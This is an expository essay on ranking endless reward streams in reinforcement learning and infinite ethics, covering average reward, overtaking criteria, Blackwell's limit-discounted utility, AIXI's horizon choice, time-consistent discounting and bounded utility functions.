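The paper's title is somewhat too strong, since the return from a fixed starting state does rank every pair of policies. Naik and colleagues reject that ranking because it favours the early part of the agent's life, and moral philosophers object to discounting for much the same reason.

The usual discounted algorithms do not maximise the average, because they pick the action with the highest return from the current state. Naik and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a delayed reward of 2. Suppose either choice takes five steps and the 2 arrives on the fifth. The average rewards per step are 0.2 and 0.4, but a discounting agent waits for the 2 only if 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, so γ must be above about 0.84. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions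 has a critical γ beyond which the discounted choice also maximises the average. But this critical value depends on how long actions take to have effects, which the agent doesn't know beforehand, and most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, reduce this instability. They treat average reward as the goal and γ as a setting of the algorithm. Their starting point is a result that the mathematician David Blackwell published in 1962, which splits the discounted return from a state s into two main parts:

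v(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + d(s) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

The differential value d(s) is the total amount by which the rewards from s onwards exceed the average. For example, suppose an agent moves in a circle through states A, B and C, and receives 3 for the move from A to B and 0 for the others. The average reward is 1. With γ at 0.99, the returns from A, B and C are about 101, 99 and 100. Almost all of each return is the shared 100, and the differential values are only 1, −1 and 0. If the agent estimates the average reward and subtracts it from every reward, it has to learn only these small numbers. In experiments, this improved learning, and the benefit grew as γ approached 1.

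Average reward is still a minority approach in deep learning. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) calls discounting a "crutch" for achieving good long-run averages, but reports that few deep learning algorithms maximise the average directly. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that subtracting the average reward improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm it tested, all of which used discounting. Theory has advanced faster. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (2025) gives convergence results for a form of Q-learning in tasks where actions take varying amounts of time, but *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers many fundamental statistical questions about average reward open.

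### What the average leaves out

The streams (1000, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) have the same long-run average. After n steps the average of the first is 1 + 999/n, which approaches 1 as n grows. Average reward therefore violates the Pareto principle, and Jonsson describes this violation as the standard criticism of average reward. Even infinitely many gains can leave the average unchanged if they become rare enough. A stream with a 1 at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0 everywhere else, has an average of 0, the same as a stream with no rewards.

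Under the average-reward criterion, infinitarian paralysis returns for acts with finite effects, as Bostrom noted of averages in general. An early act still matters if its effects last for ever, for example if it permanently commits a factory to one of two settings. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) deals with environments of this kind, where the average can depend on where the agent starts. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) makes a common assumption under which every starting state has the same average, and notes that the average then gives no information about which states are better than others.

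Real learning algorithms need not be indifferent in this way. They usually choose actions by comparing differential values, which do reflect finite gains. In the circular example, an agent that starts in A rather than C is ahead by 1. The stated objective still leads to paralysis, but a program that pursues it may behave more sensibly than it requires.

The average also has a defence based on axioms. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, keeps completeness and continuity, which he considers attractive in themselves, and weakens Pareto instead. (The Cesàro average is another name for the long-run average.) His uniform Pareto principle ranks one stream above another if it is better at every time by at least some fixed amount. He proves that, among bounded streams that have an average, ranking by the average is the only complete ranking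 that satisfies uniform Pareto, continuity and two further conditions:

- Giving an extra amount of utility to one generation is exactly as good as giving it to any other.
- Suppose we replace everything after step T in each stream with that stream's average up to T. If the first stream is then at least as good for every large enough T, it is at least as good overall.

The first condition permits moving utility among the first T generations. The proof does this until the stream with the higher average is better by the same amount at every time. Uniform Pareto then ranks that stream higher.

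Someone who thinks finite gains matter should probably reject continuity. For any positive ε, the stream (1 + ε, 1 + ε, ...) has a higher average than (1000, 1, 1, ...), so it ranks higher. Since ε can be arbitrarily close to 0, continuity then requires (1, 1, 1, ...) to be at least as good as (1000, 1, 1, ...). Without continuity, one could say that any permanent gain outweighs a single gain of 999, but the single gain still counts when nothing else differs.

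Some bounded streams have no average. In the stream with one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the running average swings forever between about one third and two thirds. Nakamura shows how to extend the average ranking to all bounded streams, but the extension isn't unique. His construction uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, which depends on a form of the axiom of choice, so it doesn't provide a rule a program could follow.

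### Overtaking, average overtaking and the discounted limit

Nakamura also proves that, for bounded streams that have an average, the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ approaches that average as γ approaches 1. This helps to show why finite gains don't affect the average. The discounted returns of (1000, 1, 1, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) differ by 999 for every γ. Multiplying by 1 − γ shrinks this difference to 9.99 when γ is 0.99 and to about 0.001 when γ is 0.999999. Without this factor, the limit of the difference is 999.

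This is one of three criteria that are finer than the average. To write them down, let D_T be the lead of a stream u over a stream v after T steps:

D_T = (u₁ − v₁) + (u₂ − v₂) + ... + (u_T − v_T)

The lower limit of a sequence, written liminf, is its limit if it has one. Otherwise it is the lowest value that the sequence keeps returning to or approaching, so the lower limit of 1, 0, 1, 0, ... is 0.

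| Criterion | u is at least as good as v if |
|---|---|
| Average reward | liminf of D_T/T is at least 0 |
| Overtaking | liminf of D_T is at least 0 |
| Average overtaking | liminf of (D₁ + D₂ + ... + D_T)/T is at least 0 |
| Limit of discounted differences | liminf of (u₁ − v₁) + γ(u₂ − v₂) + γ²(u₃ − v₃) + ... is at least 0 as γ rises to 1 |

Blackwell introduced the last criterion in 1962, and Arthur Veinott introduced average overtaking in 1966. Ethicists call Blackwell's criterion limit-discounted utilitarianism. All three finer criteria satisfy Pareto, finite anonymity and stationarity.

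Blackwell's formula for the discounted return shows how his criterion ranks two policies. If their average rewards are r̄₁ and r̄₂ and their differential values are d₁ and d₂, their returns differ by

(r̄₁ − r̄₂)/(1 − γ) + (d₁ − d₂) + an error that vanishes

The criterion compares averages first, because when they differ, the first term grows without limit and outweighs any finite gain. It uses the differential values only to break ties.

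A permanent gain of a billionth of a unit per step therefore outweighs any finite loss. The Atari agent had the opposite fault, since it let the first minute outweigh an endless future. A defender can reply that the billionths eventually add up to more than the loss. This reply is good if the future is endless and gains at some times can make up for losses at others, but it will not persuade someone who doubts either condition.

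### Jonsson's example

Jonsson compares the criteria in an MDP with three states. The agent makes a single choice, after which it alternates for ever between two states, with rewards of 2 and 0. Its choice is between the streams

u = (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and v = (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...)

The second stream is the first one delayed by a step, with a reward of c to fill the gap.

Both streams have an average of 1, so average reward ranks them equally whatever c is. The total reward of u minus that of v is 2 − c after an odd number of steps and −c after an even number. If c is between 0 and 2, this difference keeps changing sign, so overtaking doesn't rank the streams. But the mean of 2 − c and −c is 1 − c, so average overtaking ranks u higher if c is below 1, v higher if c is above 1, and the two equally if c is 1.

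Taking the limit of discounted returns gives the same result. The return of u is 2/(1 − γ²), and the return of v is c plus γ times the return of u. The difference is 2/(1 + γ) − c, which approaches 1 − c as γ rises to 1. An agent with a fixed γ of 0.99 would switch from u to v at a c of about 1.005 rather than 1, so in this simple case ordinary discounting gives nearly the same answer.

The stream's average reward is 1 per step, so it makes sense that a reward of 1 compensates for delaying it by one step. By similar reasoning, (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is better than (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) by half a unit. Average reward ranks those two as equal, the ranking that Lauwers showed to be inconsistent with Pareto, finite anonymity and stationarity.

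### Jonsson's axioms

Jonsson offers five axioms in reply to the possible objection that average overtaking is just one arbitrary way of handling an infinite sum. Three are Pareto, finite anonymity and stationarity. For the fourth, suppose we replace everything after step n with 0s in both streams, and u is better than v for every large enough n. Then u must be at least as good as v overall. Under the fifth, adding the same stream to both u and v doesn't change their ranking.

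His Theorem 1 concerns stationary policies, which always take the same action in the same state, in MDPs with finitely many states and actions. If a ranking satisfies the five axioms and places one stationary policy at least as high as all the others, then average overtaking also places that policy at least as high as all the others. So anyone who accepts the axioms and can identify a best stationary policy has no reason to object to how average overtaking ranks that policy.

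For the proof, let σ be the stream of leads (D₁, D₂, D₃, ...). Subtracting (0, D₁, D₂, ...) from σ gives the differences u₁ − v₁, u₂ − v₂ and so on. By the fifth axiom only differences matter, so comparing u with v is the same as comparing σ with a copy of σ that starts one step later, after a 0. Jonsson shows that σ can be at least as good as its delayed copy only if the average of σ is at least 0, which is the condition for u to be at least as good as v under average overtaking.

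The axioms are strong enough to imply that a stream with a higher average is always better. Anyone who cannot accept that a permanent gain of a billionth outweighs a finite catastrophe must therefore reject at least one of them. The fifth is a natural one to consider rejecting first, because it rules out giving extra weight to the worst-off generations.

Under the overtaking rule there may be no best policy, and Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee one. Average overtaking avoids this problem because it ranks every pair of streams that stationary policies produce in a finite MDP. If two of these streams have different averages, the one with the higher average ranks higher. If their averages are equal, both streams eventually gain the same total reward over each full cycle, so one stream's lead over the other in total reward also ends up repeating. The lead therefore has an average, which determines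 the ranking.

### Whether an agent needs to compare anything else

Ben West, in *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, suggests that this may be all the completeness we need. He finds the restriction to finitely many choices plausible even if the universe is infinite, though at first he thought it just removed the difficulty. A person's brain has finitely many neurons, so there may be only finitely many states the person could be in during any period of time. Earlier criteria such as overtaking left simple pairs of streams unranked, and nobody had a good reason to think that a decision-maker would never face such pairs. West thinks there is a good reason to expect this of the pairs that limit-discounted utilitarianism leaves unranked.

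The argument has two gaps. It limits the states of the brain but not those of the world, and the value of a stream depends on the world. It also requires the policy to be stationary. A simple example in *When Can an Infinite-Stream Evaluation Support Dynamic Programming?* (Xu 2026) shows how much this condition matters. An agent has a single state and two actions, worth 0 and 1. If its policy can change over time and use chance, it can produce every stream of expected rewards between 0 and 1, and the impossibility results apply in full. One such stream has one 1, two 0s, four 1s and so on, and none of the four criteria can rank it against a steady reward of one half. A finite brain couldn't count such blocks for ever on its own, which supports West's argument, but it could use a calendar to keep track.

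West himself raises two other problems. An MDP has fixed rewards, but we may learn that a state is better or worse than we thought, for example if insects turn out to be more conscious than we expected. There is also always some chance that the finite model is wrong, in which case the agent needs a way to weigh streams that the criterion can't rank, and the problems of paralysis and fanaticism come back.

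A commenter on the post objected that discounted MDPs have an effective horizon, after which nothing matters much. The reply, which credits Jonsson, was that this is true for any fixed γ but not in the limit, because the horizon moves further away as γ rises and no finite stretch of time determines the ranking.

Another commenter pointed out that the criterion depends on the order of the values. Rearranging (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) into (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...) lowers its average from one half to one third. The objection is more serious for people scattered through space than for moments in time.

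Commenters also discuss whether a program could compare all computable streams. One offered a flawed proof that it couldn't. Another reported a different proof that no computable ordering of all streams of whole numbers respects Pareto. The difficulty is easy to see for a program that reads the streams entry by entry. To rate two copies of (0, 0, 0, ...) equally good, it has to stop reading at some point. If we then change an entry after that point in one copy to a 1, the program still rates the streams equal, which violates Pareto. A program that receives the finite description of an MDP and a stationary policy can avoid this problem by calculating the averages and differential values from the description.

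### What an agent can compute one step at a time

A learning agent usually needs more than a correct ranking. With discounting, the Bellman equation lets it summarise an endless future in one number and update that number at each step. Xu examines which other ways of evaluating endless streams allow a similar summary and update.

The evaluation must first give a value to every option the agent might compare. Ramanujan summation, a method for assigning finite values to divergent series, can fail to do this. In the version Xu studies, (1, 1, 1, ...) has a value of one half and (0, 0, 0, ...) has a value of 0, but (1, 0, 0, ...) has no value. An agent using this version couldn't compare taking a 1 now with taking nothing if every later reward were 0.

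Even if every reward stream has a value, updating that value may take more than one number. Consider an agent that discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step and also multiplies every reward after the present one by 0.5. It gives (0.45, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, ...) the same value, 0.45. If we delay both streams by a step, their values become about 0.20 and 0.41. The old value alone therefore can't determine the new one, and the agent has to keep a second number, the ordinary discounted return.

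Xu proves how many numbers are needed to summarize a stream exactly when it is evaluated by a weighted sum whose weights have a finite total. Delaying a stream shifts the weights that apply to it. Under geometric discounting, the shifted weights are a multiple of the old ones, so one number is enough. A mixture of several discount factors needs one number for each. With the weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, each further shift gives weights that no combination of the earlier ones can match, so no finite list of numbers is enough.

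These power-law weights give the distant future much more weight than geometric discounting does. At the ten-thousandth step, the power-law weight is 10⁻⁸, while a discount factor of 0.99 gives a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. An agent with a small fixed memory can therefore use geometric discounting exactly, but not a rule that gives later times much more weight.

Undiscounted sums have a simpler problem. Suppose an evaluation E gives the ordinary total for streams that end in 0s, and calculates the value of any stream from its first reward and the value of the rest. The stream (c, v, 0, 0, ...) has a total of c + v, so E(c, x) = c + E(x) for every reward c and stream x. But (2, 2, 2, ...) is a 2 followed by itself, so E = 2 + E, which has no finite solution, just like the Bellman equation with γ = 1. The same is true of (1, 1, 1, ...), so no such evaluation can use finite values to compare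 these two streams, the simplest pair in infinite ethics.

This argument doesn't apply to the long-run average, which gives every stream that ends in 0s a value of 0, whatever its total. The average is also easy to update, since putting a reward in front of a stream leaves it unchanged. But because the current reward doesn't affect the average, an agent that uses only the average has no reason to take 1,000 now rather than nothing.

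The limit of the discounted return itself obeys the addition rule and counts current rewards, but in a finite MDP it is finite from every state only if the average reward from every state is 0. If all states share the same average, subtracting it from every reward makes this true. The differential values then satisfy

d(s) = expected value of [r − r̄ + d(next state)]

An agent that learns both r̄ and these values has the information it needs to compare policies by Blackwell's criterion. A step-by-step learner can therefore treat different times fairly, at least in a small, stable world, provided it also accepts that permanent gains take priority over finite ones.

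Xu's memory theorem covers only exact summaries that vary continuously with the stream and don't use a clock. A program that knows the date can calculate any fixed set of weights with a single value for each date. It could also approximate power-law weights by running several discount factors side by side, which takes one more number for each factor.

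## AIXI and the choice of a horizon

Average reward and its refinements work best in small worlds with known rules. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that starts out knowing almost nothing about its world and assumes only that a computer program could simulate it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000, and his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) argues that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

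At each step AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment ν and gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. An environment that needs 10 more bits than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight. As the agent gains experience, weight shifts to the environments that predicted it well. At step k, AIXI follows the plan with the highest expected value, across all these environments, of

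r_k + r_(k+1) + ... + r_m

No computer can carry out this calculation in full, so AIXI is a theoretical ideal.

The formula leaves open the value of m, the last step whose reward counts. The horizon is the number of steps from k to m, and Hutter calls its choice "the only significant arbitrariness" in the model. This somewhat understates the arbitrariness, because program lengths, and therefore the agent's starting weights, depend on the choice of programming language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike 2016) shows that an unlucky choice of these weights can make AIXI misbehave drastically. But the weights determine what the agent expects, while the horizon determines which rewards it cares about and therefore how it values an endless future.

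### Fixed and infinite lifetimes

The simplest option is to pick a lifetime m and add up the rewards until then, as *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) does. Every stream then has a finite value, and all steps within the lifetime count equally. But later steps count for nothing, so the agent would not give up even the smallest reward at step m for an endless run of high rewards starting at step m + 1. Ignoring later rewards violates Pareto. It also violates finite anonymity, because moving a reward from step m to step m + 1 removes it from the sum.

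Hutter's own objection is that, in practice, we usually don't know the lifetime m in advance, because how long we let an agent run depends on how well it does. He suggests that any simple and sufficiently large number might do, such as 2^(2^16), which has 19,729 digits. But he isn't sure whether the choice is a minor detail or a central problem. One could try to avoid the choice by letting m go to infinity.

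*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter 2006) gives a simple example of why, in Hutter's phrase, immortal agents are lazy. An agent receives a single reward, the first time it performs a certain action. The reward is (k − 1)/k if it acts at step k, so 1/2 at step 2, 2/3 at step 3, and so on. An agent with a lifetime of 100 steps waits until the last one and gets 0.99. An agent with a longer lifetime waits longer, and one with an infinite lifetime waits forever and gets nothing, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

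The overtaking rule ranks these plans sensibly, with acting at step 12 above acting at step 11, acting at step 11 above acting at step 10, and never acting at the bottom. But no plan is best, and an agent that keeps switching to a better one never acts, which is the worst plan. Jonsson's finite MDPs exclude this case because the reward for an action in them can't depend on the time step.

In Hutter's earlier version of the example, an agent that works for k days in a row can then take k² days off. It gets a reward of 1 for each day off and 0 for each day of work. With a lifetime of 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With an infinite lifetime, another day of work always leads to a longer holiday later, so the agent works for ever. This time, it could get the highest possible long-run average reward, 1, by working 1 day and resting 1, working 2 and resting 4, working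 3 and resting 9, and so on, because the share of working days shrinks towards zero. The agent misses this plan because it chooses the first move that remains best as a finite lifetime grows longer, and never compares endless plans directly.

The procrastination paradox is a related problem about an agent's trust in its later versions. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some time, no matter when. At each step, it waits if it can prove that it will press the button later. If every later version follows the same rule and trusts the next one's reasoning, the button is never pressed. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that naive designs can fail in this way in a model of self-modifying agents based on formal logic.

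Yudkowsky (2013) describes a theorem that helps to explain the paradox. If every theory in an infinite series extends ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next one is sound, then none of them can be true of the ordinary whole numbers. They hold only in structures that also contain infinitely large "numbers", where, loosely speaking, the button press can happen at a step that no agent ever reaches.

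Discounting makes later rewards worth less, which removes the reason for waiting indefinitely in both cases. With γ at 0.99, Hutter's lazy agent at step k compares a reward of (k − 1)/k for acting now with 0.99 × k/(k + 1) for acting one step later. Waiting is better only while k² is below 100, so the agent can act at step 10 and get 0.9. With γ at 0.9999, it waits until step 100. The waiting time grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the laziness returns if we try to remove the discount this way.

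### Moving horizons and changes of mind

A designer can also let the agent look a fixed number of steps ahead, so that the horizon moves forward as the agent does. Chess programs that search to a fixed depth work like this. *Time Consistent Discounting* considers an agent that counts only the rewards of the present step and the next one. At step 2 of Hutter's game, the agent can get a reward of 1/2 by acting immediately or 2/3 by acting one step later. It waits, intending to act at step 3. But at step 3 it can get 2/3 immediately or 3/4 by waiting, so it waits again. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent never acts, despite its short horizon.

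This agent is time-inconsistent: it makes a plan and then abandons it without learning anything new. It could do better if it knew this about itself. *Time Consistent Discounting* treats the agent's successive selves as players in a game. This game has two stable arrangements. In the first, the agent acts at the first even step it reaches, and in the second, it acts at the first odd step. Starting at step 2, the agent gets 1/2 under the first arrangement and 2/3 under the second. In other games, the selves may disagree about which arrangement is better, and the theory doesn't determine which one they would follow.

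The paper also proves which discounts avoid the problem. Suppose an agent at each step has a list of weights for all future dates. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if each later list is proportional to the original one over the dates that remain. Proportionality is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change any choice. It is also necessary because, if the ratio between the weights of two dates changes, we can find two rewards, one for each date, such that the agent first prefers one and later the other.

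A fixed lifetime passes this test, but a moving horizon fails it. Among discounts that depend only on the length of the delay, geometric discounting is the only one that passes, as Robert Strotz showed in 1955. Hyperbolic discounting, which economists use to model human impatience, fails. For example, an agent might divide each reward by one plus the delay in days. Then $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent prefers the smaller sum.

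We can instead assign weights to fixed dates. The quadratic discount gives step k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These weights violate stationarity. A reward of 1 at the first step beats 2.5 at the second (0.5 against 0.42), but if we delay both by a step, the larger reward wins (0.21 against 0.17). The agent's preferences still never reverse just because time passes, since each date keeps the same weight as it approaches. However, two agents with the same formula but different starting dates can rank the same future rewards differently.

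Small departures from time consistency do little harm. *Time Consistent Discounting* proves that the loss is at most roughly the total change in the discount weights from step to step, so rounding errors in a geometric discount can't produce an agent that waits forever.

### Horizons that grow with age

Hutter's 2006 paper compares the effective horizons of several discounts, where the effective horizon is the number of steps that contain half of the remaining weight. The quadratic discount gives step k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), which equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the weights from step k onwards add up to exactly 1/k. That sum halves when k doubles, so the effective horizon at step k is k. The near-harmonic discount in the table shrinks only slightly faster than 1/k, whose sum is infinite.

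| Discount | Weight of step k | Effective horizon at step k | At step 100 | At step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of 1,000,000 steps | 1, then 0 | half the remaining steps | about 499,950 | about 495,000 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.99^k | constant | 69 | 69 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | 100 | 10,000 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about k² | about 10,000 | about 100 million |

Hutter objects to geometric discounting because it fixes the agent's horizon, and for every fixed horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The problem also arises with slot machines whose payout rates the agent doesn't know. Under any geometric discount, the best policy can settle on an inferior machine forever, because the benefits of further experiments come too late to count for much. With a quadratic discount, the agent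 looks further ahead as it ages, and in such problems it eventually performs as well as if it had known the payout rates. Hutter also finds the quadratic discount natural, since people aged k years seldom plan more than about k years ahead.

But a young agent with a quadratic discount is very impatient. In the game that pays (k − 1)/k for acting at step k, it acts at step 2 and gets 1/2, while the geometric agent waits for 0.9.

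As the quadratic agent ages, it values its future much as an agent that maximises average reward would. Hutter proves that if the average reward and the agent's weighted average of its future rewards both approach limits, the two limits are equal. For example, in a stream of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the average reward and the quadratic agent's valuation both approach one half. The geometric agent's valuation swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 for ever, because the runs become much longer than its horizon. But the quadratic agent still counts every finite gain, unlike an agent that maximises only the average.

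In his 2003 paper, Hutter prefers what he calls the universal discount. It gives step k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number k. Its effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. His reason is that an environment can imitate any steeper discount by shrinking its own rewards. As a view about the value of different times, however, the universal discount is very strange, because step 10^100 has a short description and so gets far more weight than most of the steps before it, whose numbers have no such description.

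### The share left for the endless tail

Leike's general definition of a discount requires only that the weights have a finite sum, a property called summability. The geometric, quadratic, near-harmonic and universal discounts are all summable.

Because the weights have a finite total, the sum of the weights from step n onwards tends to zero as n grows. Leike uses this to compare policies when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If two policies act alike from step t until just before step m, their values at step t, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1, differ by at most the fraction of the weight from step t onwards that belongs to step m and later.

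For an agent at step 100, 99 per cent of the remaining weight falls before about step 558 with γ at 0.99, before step 10,000 with the quadratic discount, and before about step 10^200 with the near-harmonic discount. These differences would matter for any actual plan. But however slowly the weights shrink, the agent gives 99 per cent of its concern to a finite stretch of time and 1 per cent to the infinite remainder, which is again the dictatorship of the present.

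### The continuity requirement

AIXI maximises a sum of rewards, but we might want an agent that evaluates its history in some other way. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the sum with a utility function, which gives a number to each possible history of actions and observations. They show that a best policy exists if this function is continuous. Continuity means that for any endless history and any margin of error, some finite beginning of the history fixes its utility to within that margin, whatever happens afterwards.

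A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous, because rewards far enough in the future can change the total only slightly. The payoff in the game that pays (k − 1)/k is not continuous, because however long the agent has waited, its final total could still be 0 or very close to 1. Wyeth and Hutter use the same game to warn that some utility functions have no best policy.

Continuity helps when there is an infinite list of better and better plans. The agent has finitely many actions and possible observations at each step, so infinitely many plans on the list must agree about the first step, infinitely many of those must also agree about the second, and so on. These shared steps make up a limiting plan. If utility is continuous, the limiting plan's value is the limit of the values on the list, so it is at least as good as every plan on the list. In the lazy agent's game, the values of the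 plans "act at step 2", "act at step 3" and so on approach 1, but their limiting plan is "never act", which is worth 0.

Continuity rules out many natural views about infinite worlds. The long-run average is not continuous, because the finite beginning of a history does not constrain it. Neither is a utility of 1 for histories in which something good happens infinitely often and 0 for all others, nor a utility of 1 for surviving for ever and 0 for dying at any time. The survival example also shows that a best policy can exist without continuity, since if one action is always safe, always taking it is a best policy.

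Continuity also conflicts with two of the principles for ranking streams, finite anonymity and Pareto, taken together. Finite anonymity makes (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), (0, 1, 0, 0, ...), (0, 0, 1, 0, ...) and so on equally good. Each stream in this sequence agrees with (0, 0, 0, ...) for one step longer than the last, so continuity gives (0, 0, 0, ...) the same utility, which violates Pareto. This is a simple relative of Diamond's theorem, but here the measure of distance between streams isn't arbitrary, because it is the one that guarantees a best policy.

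Since there are finitely many possibilities at each step, a continuous utility function must be bounded, and for any margin there is a step, the same for all histories, after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than that margin. So the dictatorship of the present applies to any agent with a continuous utility function, not just one that maximizes a weighted sum. This holds even if the agent cares about patterns, variety or fairness over time.

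### Histories that end

Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output after a while, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The agent therefore assigns endless histories a total probability of less than 1. On one interpretation, the remainder is the chance that the agent dies. The utility function then has to cover finite histories too, and the standard choice is to count only the rewards received before the history ends, as if all later rewards were 0.

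The zero point of the reward scale therefore matters. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky action gives 2, but the risky one has an even chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Subtracting 3 from every reward doesn't change the ranking of endless reward streams, but it makes death attractive because death stops the negative rewards. Always playing safe is then worth −2, and always taking the risk is worth −1/3.

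Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for identifying the missing probability with death, and they propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. One way is to assume the worst possible continuation. When the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same values as before. In the risky environment the lowest reward is 1, so the agent assumes that it will get at least 1 at every later step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, more than the safe one. They note that ignorance alone doesn't justify such pessimism, so other rules are possible.

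Continuity also requires a history that ends late enough to have almost the same utility as any endless history that begins in the same way. A civilisation that flourishes for some finite time and then dies out must therefore be almost as good as one that flourishes for ever. People who find this unacceptable have to give up continuity, and with it the general guarantee that their agent has a best policy.

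### A limit on total reward

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoid discounting in their measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected total reward in every computable environment, with more weight on simpler ones. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reject geometric discounting because an agent with γ = 0.95 would not plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and because they want a single definition of intelligence rather than one for each γ. They consider the quadratic discount more promising, but choose the simpler solution of admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

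If rewards are never negative, all four principles can hold together under this limit. Every stream has a finite total, so the ranking is complete. Any improvement raises the total, moving a reward to another date leaves it unchanged, and putting the same reward before two streams doesn't change their order. Basu and Mitra's theorem doesn't apply, because the limit excludes most of the streams that the theorem covers. There is also no common date after which rewards stop mattering, since an environment can give its entire reward of 1 at step 10^100.

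However, the limit excludes the worlds that infinite ethics is about. Any constant reward above zero, however small, eventually adds up to more than the limit, so (2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...) are both ruled out. An endless good life can be represented only with rewards that shrink over time, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and someone still has to decide how quickly they shrink. The limit doesn't prevent laziness either, because the game that gives a reward of (k − 1)/k never gives more than 1 in total and is therefore allowed.

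If negative rewards are possible, the total reward may not exist. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of an environment whose rewards alternate between −1 and 1 whatever the agent does. The paper therefore considers only environments where every agent's expected total exists and lies between −1 and 1.

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter account of the same measure, acknowledges that outside artificial games it may seem odd for a limit on value to be a property of the environment. Because reward is strictly an interpretation of the state of the world, the paper suggests that a separate goal system should assign the rewards and keep them within the limit. On that view, the world may contain endless good, and the limit restricts only how much of it the agent's score can reflect.

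The limit is also hard to apply. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that we can't know whether a given program will stay within it. Geometric discounting would solve that problem, but it gives the least weight to the later steps, when the agent has probably learned the most. The paper therefore tests agents in trials of a fixed length, with a limit on each reward and no discount.

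## Agents with bounded utility functions

Legg and Hutter kept an agent's total reward finite by excluding every environment that could pay out too much. A designer can instead allow any environment and limit the score. A bounded utility function has a ceiling on the value of a whole history or world, however much good it contains. One example, for a world with n good lives in total, is

U(n) = 1 − exp(−n/10^10)

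where exp(x) means e to the power x. An empty world scores 0, a world with ten billion good lives scores about 0.63, and one with a hundred billion scores 0.99995. No world scores above 1.

This is a stronger limit than the Atari agents' reward clipping, which caps only the reward at each step. U also treats different times equally, because it depends on how many good lives there are, not on when people live them. The continuity requirement for AIXI already implies some upper limit, but the main arguments for a limit are about gambles.

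### The St Petersburg gamble

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 good lives if heads first comes up on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The expected number of lives is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

which is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. An agent that values each life equally would therefore give up any number of certain lives for a ticket. An agent with the utility function U values the ticket at only about 33 certain lives. The prize passes ten billion lives after 33 tosses, and from then on the possible prizes add very little.

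Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that agents with unbounded utility functions not only overpay for gambles but also accept certain losses. They imagine Lin, who values every extra dollar equally and owns a St Petersburg ticket that pays in dollars. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate but identical gamble and to add $100. The taxi to the stranger costs $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has just paid $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses to swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever finite amount the other ticket had paid, so she was certain to end up worse off than if she had stayed home.

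Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another given every possible answer to some question, it is at least as good overall, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. The version for finitely many answers is a foundation of standard decision theory, and Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting it support the infinite version equally well. Someone who rejects the finite version can reject both.

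Bounded utility is sufficient but not necessary to satisfy the principle. The principle rules out an endless series of options, each at least twice as good as the one before, but it still allows some options to be infinitely better than others. For example, someone could consider a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, and prefer any chance of the aquarium to the certainty of the park. The principle even permits an agent to give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on forever, but it doesn't permit the reverse, where each day's happiness has absolute priority over that of the day before.

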